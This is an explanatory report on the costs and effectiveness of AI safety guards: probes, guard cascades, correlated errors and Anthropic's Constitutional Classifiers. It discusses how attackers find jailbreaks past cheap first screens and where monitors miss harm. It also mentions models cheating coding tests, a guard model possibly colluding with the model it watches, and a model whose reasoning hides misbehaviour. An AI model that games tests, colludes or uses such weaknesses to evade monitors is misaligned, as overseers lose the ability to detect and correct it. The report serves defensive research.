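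*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power to tasks their owners never authorised. Diversion raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, but each owner treats that risk as fixed because one company barely affects it. Owners can pay for verification that discourages diversion. In the model, more verification doesn't always leave people better off, because when every company verifies more, wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help.

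### Liability and regulation

Liability narrows the gap by making companies pay for harm to others. American negligence law has its own version of the break-even condition, called the Hand formula after Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

A company can't necessarily defend itself by showing that its competitors omit the precaution too. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, cites a case in which tugboat operators had a duty to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of what was customary in the industry. It argues that companies with AI safety logs likewise have a duty to act on them. But a company that can't afford to follow up thousands of false flags might then decide that it is legally safer not to run the guard.

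Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and direct regulation depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run. A shop probably knows more about its refund mistakes than a regulator does, which favours liability. Requiring every provider to check all its traffic would waste money at a shop with a base rate of 1 in 100,000. But liability does little for a scam victim who never learns that a chatbot wrote the message.

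Liability and regulation fail in different cases, so Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally best. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards increase safety investment, but strict ones reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

### Can the spending be concentrated?

The CeSIA researchers recommend building guards from strong general models, which spotted harmful prompts better than specialised products in their tests. They acknowledge that this could nearly double computing costs, but think the expense is justified for critical uses. Sceptics reply that the total bill is too large for a company serving the general public to justify on ordinary traffic. They add that any guard will refuse harmless requests often enough to irritate users.

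Doubling the cost is a reasonable upper estimate when the guard is as large as the deployed model. If the model priced at $1 and $5 in the round-price example checked its own exchanges, it would add 56% to the cost with a one-word verdict and 89% with 300 tokens of reasoning, and a stronger guard would add far more.

The total bill and the harm prevented both grow roughly in proportion to the number of exchanges, so volume doesn't affect whether a check breaks even. The sceptics have a better case when they point out that an ordinary request is likely to do little harm. If 1 in 100,000 chats causes a $20 loss, a check with 80% recall prevents $0.00016 of loss per chat. Even having the cheap model check itself would cost $0.0025 per chat, plus $0.0010 for false alarms, which is about 22 times as much as it saves. Even a free check would lose money, because the false alarms alone cost about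 six times the loss prevented.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a lab can spend heavily on safety for a few actions without adding much to its total costs. The post is answering the common objection that competitors will undercut any lab that spends heavily on safety, which it says assumes the same spending on every action. A safety measure that costs 100 times as much as the action, used on 0.1% of actions, adds only about 10% to the total cost. The formula *s* × *v* × *r* gives the same answer, but whether the money is well spent depends on how much of the harm comes from the chosen 0.1%.

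At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, with the $500 loss and the original $0.0125 guard, checking a million exchanges costs $13,500 and saves $4,000. If the company can pick out 1% of the traffic that contains eight of the ten harmful exchanges, the base rate within that 1% is 1 in 1,250. Checking it costs $135, including false alarms, and saves $3,200 on average. Checking the rest would cost about $13,400 and save $800. If the company picked the 1% at random, the base rate would stay at 1 in 100,000 and the check would still lose money.

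Picking the right 1% to check is easiest when the danger comes from the action itself. The shop's software doesn't need a model to detect that a reply promises a $500 refund, and an agent has to call a particular tool to alter a production database. The forum post also suggests arranging work so that critical actions pass through a few controlled points, much as companies let only a few trusted employees use the bank account.

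Misuse is harder to isolate. Anthropic warns that capable attackers make dangerous biology look like ordinary research, and some attackers split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. The company then has to screen all its traffic to find the suspicious 1%. In the million-exchange example, the concentrated check leaves a surplus of $3,065, so the screening must cost less than about 0.3 cents per exchange to preserve any benefit.

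## How much stronger does the guard have to be?

A guard has to be capable enough to understand what it reads. In published tests, making it larger beyond that point helped little, and training it for the job or telling it exactly what to look for often helped more. Most of those tests used guards no stronger than the model they watched, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a large guard would work on a small model.

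### Disguised, specialised and very long content

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports one of the few published tests that include a stronger guard. The task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to the deployed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guards were three models given the same prompt (the weaker Flash Lite, Flash itself and the stronger Pro) and a range of probes that read Flash's activations. Some of the harmless test cases resembled attacks, such as a question about how a well-known breach happened, so the guard had to judge what the user wanted.

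| Test | Flash Lite (weaker) | Flash (same model) | Pro (stronger) | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks rewritten as stories, share missed | 42% | 21% | 34% | 42% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages, share missed | 27% | 14% | 21% | 26% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts, share missed | 55% | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| Harmless security questions, share flagged | 26% | 14% | 7% | 7% |

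Moving from Flash Lite to Flash halved the misses on disguised and gradual attacks and cut those in very long prompts to about a ninth. The gain on plain, short attacks was only three percentage points. Moving from Flash to Pro halved the false alarms on security questions, but Pro missed more attacks of every kind than Flash did, including a third of the story versions of attacks, which Pro had written itself.

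Pro may understand the prompts as well as Flash does but have a higher bar for calling something an attack. A language model prompted for a verdict answers yes or no, with no threshold to adjust, so the test can't show whether the two models differ in understanding or only in where they set that bar. The error bars are also wide. Still, when Kramár and colleagues put a language model behind a probe, Flash beat Pro at every level of spending, even though they left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

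### How far a probe can go

A probe has little capability of its own and relies on what the deployed model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them mostly on real ones. The probes did about as well as language-model guards of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with roughly a millionth of the computation, and the comparison was similar when the deployed model was smaller.

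The gap was wider when the thresholds were strict enough to flag only 1% of the low-stakes conversations. The best probe then caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be accurate enough to be the only guard on a service where each false alarm blocks a customer.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares probes with text guards at detecting harmful answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. The text guards had 4 and 7 billion parameters, so both were weaker than the deployed model. The best text guard had a 99.6% chance of ranking a random harmful answer above a random safe one, and the best probe had a 98.2% chance. The 4-billion-parameter guard needed about 760,000 times as much added computation as a probe.

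Although the difference in ranking is small, the best-ranked probe raised far more false alarms than the 4-billion-parameter guard. The researchers set thresholds to flag 5% of safe answers in a calibration set, but on the test set the probe flagged 19% of safe answers and the guard flagged 5.6%. A company that had planned for 5% would get nearly four times as many false alarms from the probe as it expected.

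Probes can fail badly on data unlike their training examples. In DeepMind's tests, a simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of those inside very long prompts. A better-designed probe missed 3% of the attacks inside very long prompts, without any long training examples, but still missed about twice as many disguised and gradual attacks as Flash did. Single words can also mislead a probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that a harmless question about an emergency exit triggered their probe, and that jokes could lower the score of a serious request.

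Some of this is easy to fix. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the probe's intended setting to its training data improved it noticeably, and with more of them it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter model used as a prompted guard. The language models didn't get the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy by up to 10% on some categories of harmful prompt by using a probe that takes into account how activations combine.

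A company that often updates its cheap model has another reason to be cautious about relying on a probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to one version of the model, so an update can make it unreliable. A text guard doesn't depend on the deployed model's internals.

### A larger guard or a trained one

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) allows a fairly clean comparison between the effects of a guard's size and its training. OpenAI made the two guards, which have about 120 and 20 billion parameters, by training its general gpt-oss models to apply a written policy. The company's internal test gives the guard several policies at once and counts a case as correct only if the guard judges it correctly under every policy.

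| Model | Cases fully correct |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, general model | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general model | 32.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking, stronger general model | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal guard | 52.2% |

Training added 11.5 points to the small model's score and 13.8 to the large one's. The large model has six times as many parameters, but it scored only 0.4 points higher than the small one without the training and 2.7 points higher with it. The small trained guard matched gpt-5-thinking, but only on OpenAI's own policies and labels. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries, gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the small guard scored 79.9% and the large one 79.3%.

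More specialised training can improve a guard further. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests considering one for more complex risks. But such a classifier may fail on cases unlike its training examples. *AutoMonitor-Bench* found that its fine-tuned misbehaviour monitors failed systematically in this way.

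### Does the guard need to reason?

For ordinary moderation, small guards seem to gain nothing from reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model twice on the same examples, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The model scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A classifier a third the size, also without reasoning, scored 82.90, slightly better than published reasoning guards of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and used about a hundredth of the computation.

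When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again from scratch, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the guard started writing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a 2-billion-parameter guard that doesn't reason scored 77.31 and a 3-billion-parameter one that does scored 76.56. The reasoning guards still scored slightly higher on some of the smaller test sets.

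*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that reasoning makes guards more robust, though it requires much more computation. The paper's guard reasons in its internal state instead of writing the steps out, so it runs 12.9 times faster and uses 22.4 times fewer tokens.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Na acknowledges that current moderation tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, and studied only guards trained to write out their reasoning. Deciding whether a short message is hateful is much simpler than applying the shop's refund rules to a long complaint. A frontier model such as Opus 5.5 might well benefit more from reasoning on the complaint.

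Some evidence on effort settings comes from a related task, grading answers against written criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) raised the reasoning effort of three language models to high. The cost rose by about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Luna and doubled for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the study's main conclusions stayed the same.

### What the guard knows and what it can see

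A very capable guard can still miss the right check. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to spot replies that leaked another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Xu found no sign that the more capable models did better, although with nine models only a large difference would have shown.

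Telling the guards to check whether the value suited the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% in a related test. When the leaked value looked just as plausible as the right one, no instruction helped, and every model did no better than guessing. Xu proves that no guard reading only that exchange could do better. When Xu supplied both the correct value and a rule for comparing it with the reply, all six models tested were right every time. With the correct value but no rule, they averaged 68.2%. For the shop, this means giving the guard the customer's record before paying for a better guard. With the record available, ordinary code could probably make the comparison.

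Showing the guard the deployed model's reasoning also helps. In one experiment, OpenAI had GPT-4o watch a stronger reasoning model that was learning to write code. GPT-4o read the model's reasoning as well as its actions and answers, and was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat the tests that scored the code.

Monitorability is OpenAI's term for how well a guard can predict some feature of a model's behaviour from evidence such as its reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) explains that the reasoning has to contain the relevant information and the guard has to understand it. A model can leave out a step without becoming harder to monitor if the guard knows enough to fill the gap. A more capable guard should therefore learn more from the same reasoning.

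How strong the guard has to be probably depends on how strong the guarded model is. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) had guards of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the reasoning of models that exploited loopholes in maths tasks. Larger guards did better, but going from 14 to 72 billion improved detection only slightly for such a large increase in size. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch because their reasoning was more convincing, which is encouraging for a company that deploys a small model.

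A guard may gain less from reading the reasoning of newer models. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that biased reasoning or rationalisation can mislead a guard even when the deployed model isn't trying to deceive it.

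### What each improvement has to achieve

These studies used different tests, so their gains per dollar can't be compared directly. But we can calculate how much recall each upgrade would have to add to pay for itself. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful and each harmful exchange causes a $500 loss, each percentage point of recall is worth $0.0005 per exchange. The table applies that value to the example exchange from the cost section, at current list prices.

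| Improvement | Added cost per check | Extra recall needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Give Opus 5.5 a 50-token instruction on what to check | $0.0002 | 0.4 points |
| Show Opus 5.5 500 tokens of the deployed model's reasoning | $0.0020 | 4 points |
| Have Opus 5.5 write 300 more reasoning tokens | $0.0060 | 12 points |
| Use Opus 5.5 instead of Sonnet 5.5 | $0.0080 | 16 points |
| Use Fable 5.2 instead of Opus 5.5 | $0.0160 | 32 points |

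If Opus 5.5 improved on Sonnet 5.5 as much as Flash improved on Flash Lite, the upgrade would be worth the cost for a company that mostly faces disguised attacks or very long prompts, but not for one that mostly faces plain requests. Higher recall alone can't justify Fable 5.2's price if the existing guard already catches 80% of attacks, because only 20 points are left to gain. Fewer false alarms could make up part of the difference. If each false alarm costs $1, cutting the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points is worth as much as two points of recall.

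Training is mostly a one-off cost. Suppose a company pays $1 each for 30,000 labels and gets a classifier that is as accurate as Opus 5.5 on its own traffic and as cheap to run as OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard. Each check then costs about $0.0158 less than it would with Opus 5.5, so the company recovers the $30,000 after 1.9 million checks. A service with a million exchanges a day would reach that number in two days. A shop with 10,000 a day would need more than six months, and would have to retrain the classifier if its refund policy changed before then.

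### Shared blind spots

A second opinion is worth little if the guard makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, or as the other guards. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models err together when they choose the better of two answers. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

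*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their three votes were therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Buying from a different company didn't help. The correlation averaged 0.42 between top models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, share more of their errors. Both that paper and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found more shared errors among more accurate models.

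Between the top models and small open-weight ones, however, the correlation was only 0.07, which suggests that a much stronger guard would repeat few of a small model's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch's results are less encouraging. They took the 84 most confident errors that Jev, a very cheap classifier, made on criteria graded by level, and checked how three language models had judged the same cases. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev, yet 96% of their verdicts repeated its wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have. When the test used a more expensive model from each of the same vendors, 95% of the verdicts still repeated Jev's answer.

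The human graders may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Any judge working from the text would then tend to make the same mistakes, and the remedy would be better instructions, as in Xu's tests. Both studies also compare one judge with another, whereas a guard checks an answer that a different model wrote. The guard might share more errors with that model than two judges share with each other, or fewer.

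Shared faults would matter more if a model misbehaved on purpose, because a guard built from the same model might choose not to report it. Commenters raised this worry when OpenAI described using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor its internal coding agents. The OpenAI researcher who presented the work agreed that the company has to watch for and measure collusion, but thought using mainly the strongest models made sense for now, partly because the misbehaviour found so far came mostly from an obsession with completing the task or appearing to. OpenAI also checks each run with several different guards, including older models.

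The shop would struggle to justify that arrangement, because a one-word check by the older Opus 5 costs $0.0125 and, at the losses assumed above, would have to add 25 points of recall. A small second guard such as Haiku 4.5 could read the example exchange for $0.0025 and would need to add only five points. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small models to six top ones raised the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The gain in accuracy was less consistent. On a set of safety-related comparisons, the mixed group's majority vote was right 71% of the time, against 68% for the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok, but on a general set the mixed group was right 92% of the time and the trio 93%.

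## How does a cheap first screen reduce the bill?

A cheap first screen reduces the bill by leaving the stronger guard only a small share of the traffic to read. The screen scores every exchange and passes on only those that reach a set threshold, so the average cost per exchange is

cascade cost = cost of the screen + escalation rate × cost of the stronger guard

In the round-price example, a one-word check by the stronger guard added about 280% to the cost of each answer. If the screen sends only 5% of exchanges to the stronger guard, that check adds 14% on average. The screen might be OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard, which could read each exchange and reason briefly for about $0.0002. That adds another 5%, for a total of about 19%.

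With the cheapest deployed models, a cascade is still expensive. When Opus 5.5 guards Haiku 5.5 and reasons before its verdict, checking everything adds about 3,600% to the cost of the answers. Escalating only 5% to Opus reduces this to about 180%. The same screen adds about another 50%, because Haiku's answers cost so little. Together, the screen and the escalations cost about a fifteenth as much as checking everything, but more than twice as much as the answers.

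The saving has a limit because the company pays for the screen even when it escalates nothing. If the screen costs a tenth as much as the stronger guard, escalating 10% of traffic makes the cascade five times cheaper than checking everything with the guard. Escalating 1% makes it about nine times cheaper, and saving more than tenfold would require a cheaper screen.

### What the company gives up

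A cascade usually catches fewer harmful exchanges than the stronger guard would alone, because those the screen misses never reach that guard. The table below compares the two for a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful at a cost of $500 each. The stronger guard, from the break-even example, has 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Suppose the screen catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 5% of harmless ones, and that the two guards' mistakes are unrelated.

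| Per million exchanges | Stronger guard reads everything | Screen passes on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the screen | none | $235 |
| Cost of the stronger guard | $12,500 | $625 |
| Cost of false alarms | $1,000 | $50 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 80 | 76 |
| Loss prevented | $40,000 | $38,000 |

The cascade costs about $12,600 less than a full check but prevents $2,000 less in losses. It also lowers the break-even base rate from about 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 420,000, so it can pay for itself on traffic where harm is far too rare to justify a full check.

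The more a missed harmful exchange costs, the more harm the screen has to catch. At $500 per miss, the cascade beats checking everything if the screen catches more than about 69% of the harm. At $5,000, the screen has to catch about 97%.

### Why the screen flags generously

A false alarm from the screen costs one more check, which is $0.0125 in this example. A miss costs an average of $400 in losses that the stronger guard would have prevented, since it catches four out of five harmful exchanges. It would therefore be worth sending up to about 30,000 extra harmless exchanges to the stronger guard if doing so meant it also checked one more harmful one.

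This is why a detector too inaccurate to work alone can make a good screen. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes that missed more than half of the high-stakes conversations when limited to flagging 1% of the other conversations. The probes caught substantially more of the high-stakes ones when that limit was 20% to 40%.

How much traffic a company can afford to escalate depends on what the stronger guard costs. Harmful exchanges are so rare that the escalation rate is almost the same as the screen's false-positive rate. A screen that flags 20% of harmless traffic would bring the stronger guard's overhead to about 56% in the round-price example, and to about 710% with Opus 5.5 reasoning about Haiku 5.5's answers. Companies with the cheapest deployed models therefore need a screen that is accurate at low escalation rates, which is hard to get from a cheap detector.

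### How a probe works

A probe reuses the deployed model's activations, which are long lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Engineers run labelled harmful and harmless examples through the deployed model, record the activations and fit the weights that best separate the two groups.

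*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the computation needed for two ways of screening, using Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate guard needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe produces a score for each token, and the company needs one for the whole text. Averaging all the scores works badly on long inputs. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is only 0.116. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a moving average, in which

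new average = 0.5 × current token's score + 0.5 × previous average

and the highest value reached becomes the score for the prompt. If the 20 suspicious tokens are next to one another, the moving average climbs to almost 0.9. A single stray token with a score of 0.9 would lift it only to 0.5.

The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* probe also had to classify answers while the deployed model was still writing them. Each training label applied to a whole exchange, so a harmful exchange that began harmlessly could train the probe to flag harmless openings. To address this, the researchers averaged scores over 16 tokens during training and gave the most weight to the tokens that looked most harmful. The two techniques worked better together than either did alone.

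A company can use a probe only if it can read the deployed model's activations. The shop rents its model through an API, so it normally can't. It would have to rely on a probe run by the provider, use an open-weight model, or pay for a small text guard.

### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other cheap screens for detecting prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They trained the screens on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless, and tested them on disguised dangerous questions and the earlier attacks on other guards. The conventional guards were four smaller language models that cost between 0.6% and 25% as much to run as the deployed model.

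One of the new screens was a moving-average probe, whose accuracy fell between those of the separate guards that cost 2% and 9% as much as the deployed model. A probe that simply averaged over the prompt did worse than the smallest guard. Another new screen was a copy of the deployed model's last layer, retrained to detect harmful prompts. The original layer still produced the answers, and the copy reused everything the model had computed up to that point, so it added only about one layer of computation. It detected harmful prompts slightly better than the guard that cost 25% as much as the deployed model.

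The researchers then put a guard behind each screen. This guard was as large as the deployed model, so it counts here as neither stronger nor weaker. The table applies the cascade formula to their cost figures, assuming that each screen escalates 5% of what it checks. The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative.

| Screen | Cost of the screen, as a share of the full-sized guard | Cost of the cascade at 5% escalation |
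|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Extra-small guard | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Small guard | 2% | 7% |
| Single retrained layer | 4.25% | 9.25% |
| Medium guard | 9% | 14% |
| Large guard | 25% | 30% |

Both the probe and the retrained layer cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing accuracy. A screen as expensive as the large guard could never cut it by more than a factor of four, however rarely it escalated. The retrained layer was generally the better screen, but the probe was best when the whole cascade had to cost less than 5% of what the full-sized guard costs.

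These savings may be harder to achieve with a small deployed model. The retrained layer worked well on unfamiliar attacks, apparently because it used the internal computations of a large model. A small model's computations probably contain less of the information a screen needs.

### Why a weak screen can improve the whole

In some of the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the full-sized guard alone, even though a weaker detector chose which prompts the guard read. The researchers attribute this to the two detectors making uncorrelated errors. A harmless prompt causes a false alarm only if both detectors flag it, and often only one does. A first screen that flags prompts readily therefore removes many of the guard's false alarms but few of the real attacks.

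*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer defences, explains that if two detectors err independently and both must flag a case, the cascade's recall is the product of their recalls, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. In the earlier example, recall falls from 80% to 76%, while the false-positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.005%. The company could then make the stronger guard less strict to recover some of the lost recall, and still have fewer false alarms than before.

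The benefit shrinks as the detectors' errors become more alike, and it disappears if the stronger guard repeats every mistake the screen makes. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that comes from another provider or uses a different kind of evidence. Using different evidence looks more promising, because Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between top models from different providers as among three Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a text guard's than two text guards' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the text guard's also stopped more attacks than averaging two text guards' scores.

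Shared misses do less damage in a cascade than shared false alarms. If the screen misses only attacks that the stronger guard would also miss, the cascade catches all 80 harmful exchanges in the example instead of 76. The ideal screen would miss the same attacks as the stronger guard but raise false alarms on different exchanges.

Kramár and colleagues found a similar gain at Google DeepMind. Their probe decided the clear cases alone and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the deployed model. With about 8% of cases passed on, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and some settings beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide enough that the cascade may only have equalled Flash, but even then it would save a lot of money. Beyond a certain point, passing on more cases made the results worse.

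Cascades don't always work so well. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested them on requests that combine text and images. When a second detector had to confirm the probe's flags, false positives fell to between 0% and 1.1%, but recall fell below that of the probe alone. Having the second detector read everything the probe had not flagged meant passing on 90% to 93% of the traffic, and the result was still worse than using the stronger detector alone.

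### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic turned these ideas into a system for live traffic. Every guard in the system is weaker than the Claude model it protects. The first generation used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, which added about 23% overhead. Its successor, the exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the prompt, making it harder to evade but about 50% more expensive.

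Anthropic then built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. It fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 for the second stage and used a model about a third as expensive for the first. It set the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from earlier attack tests, and at that setting the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with 77% of that spent on the first stage.

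The new system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of the saving. The updated second-stage classifier was about three times cheaper by itself, because it used a newer model and more efficient software. The cascade therefore reduced the cost by a further factor of about 1.8. The cost formula gives 2.3, and the difference may come from rounding in the published figures. Because the first stage costs a third as much as the second, a cascade couldn't have reduced the cost by more than a factor of three.

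Replacing the first stage with a probe removed most of the remaining cost. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The score for those exchanges is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Because the probe costs almost nothing, the system costs about 0.055 units per exchange, one eighth as much as the previous cascade. The table gives computing costs relative to the first generation.

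| System | Deployed model | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

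The last system costs over 40 times less than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, which is consistent with 3.5% of the first generation's 23% overhead, or about 0.8%.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate in December 2025 by running the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. At that rate, the second stage dismissed about 99% of what the probe sent it. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers. Much of that drop predates the probe, because Anthropic's later version of the first-generation system refused only 0.073% of traffic. The cascade without a probe refused the least traffic.

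An overhead of 1% is possible because the second stage is a small model guarding a large one. If the same probe passed 5.5% of Haiku 5.5's example exchanges to Opus 5.5, the overhead would be about 200%. To keep the overhead at 1%, the probe could pass on only about 1 exchange in 3,600.

A third stage could lower the bill further. Suppose the probe sends 5.5% of exchanges to OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard, which sends a tenth of those to Opus 5.5. The small guard then adds about 3% to the bill and Opus 5.5 about 20%. But each extra stage can also miss harmful exchanges. If the probe and the small guard each catch 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach them, Opus 5.5 reads only about 90% of all harmful exchanges.

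### An attacker only has to satisfy the screen

An attacker who knows how to make a request look harmless to the first screen avoids the stronger guard. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage if it is easier to fool, and that good results on a fixed set of attacks wouldn't reveal this.

Anthropic tested the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with direct attacks. It offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Attackers found these vulnerabilities at almost exactly the same rate in the two-classifier cascade as in the single exchange classifier, about one per 114,000 attempts. Adding a cheaper first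 stage therefore didn't make successful attacks noticeably more common, but the second stage was also a newer model, which may have offset some of the harm from adding the first.

Other results are less reassuring about the cascade. Its vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, while the only attack that worked on all eight questions against the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which are techniques that get past the safeguards on most questions in a subject, but the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools to find them.

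The final system did best, with one serious vulnerability found in about 1,700 hours of attacks and no universal jailbreak. But this result could be chance, so it doesn't show that the probe improved security. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the first-generation system, they would find at most one about one time in eight.

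Testing by people may also overstate how secure these guards are. In October 2026, Anthropic reported comparing an automated attack system with the best human entries on eight questions across three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the human programmes had taken weeks to months.

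There is little sign so far that such attacks are circulating. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. Participants in its reward programme and outside testers had found some privately, and these took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. The company generally runs a dedicated reward programme before deploying a significant change to its guards, so a cheaper cascade brings testing costs that don't appear in the computing bill.

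Researchers disagree about whether probes reduce or worsen this weakness. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. McKenzie and colleagues say that targeted attacks can fool linear probes, though often only when the attacker has access to the model's internals. They consider it risky to rely on a single probe for critical decisions. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

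A screen can also fail when nobody is attacking it. A harmful request does damage only if the deployed model answers it, so catching requests that the model would have refused prevents no harm. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested four text guards and three detectors that read activations, using a deployed model with 31 billion parameters. One of the text guards had about 120 billion parameters, and the others were much smaller than the deployed model. All seven caught more of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered, up to 6.4 times as many.

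The deployed model and its guards seem to rely on the same surface signs of harm, so they miss the same requests. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs of guards missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. This is a particular problem for probes, because a probe can only detect harm that is already represented in the deployed model's activations.

Loosening the first screen's threshold doesn't solve the problem. On Karne's hardest set of requests, a screen based on the deployed model's own reading of harm still missed half of the harmful requests the model would answer, even when the threshold was loose enough to flag 10% of harmless prompts. It missed only 14% of those the model would refuse. Even a perfect stronger guard behind that screen would catch no more than half of the harmful requests the model would answer. Training helped more. After Karne fine-tuned one of the small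 text guards on examples that separated a request's wording from its purpose, the guard's recall on requests the model would answer rose from 24% to 89%.

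## Which cases should be passed on when the budget is fixed?

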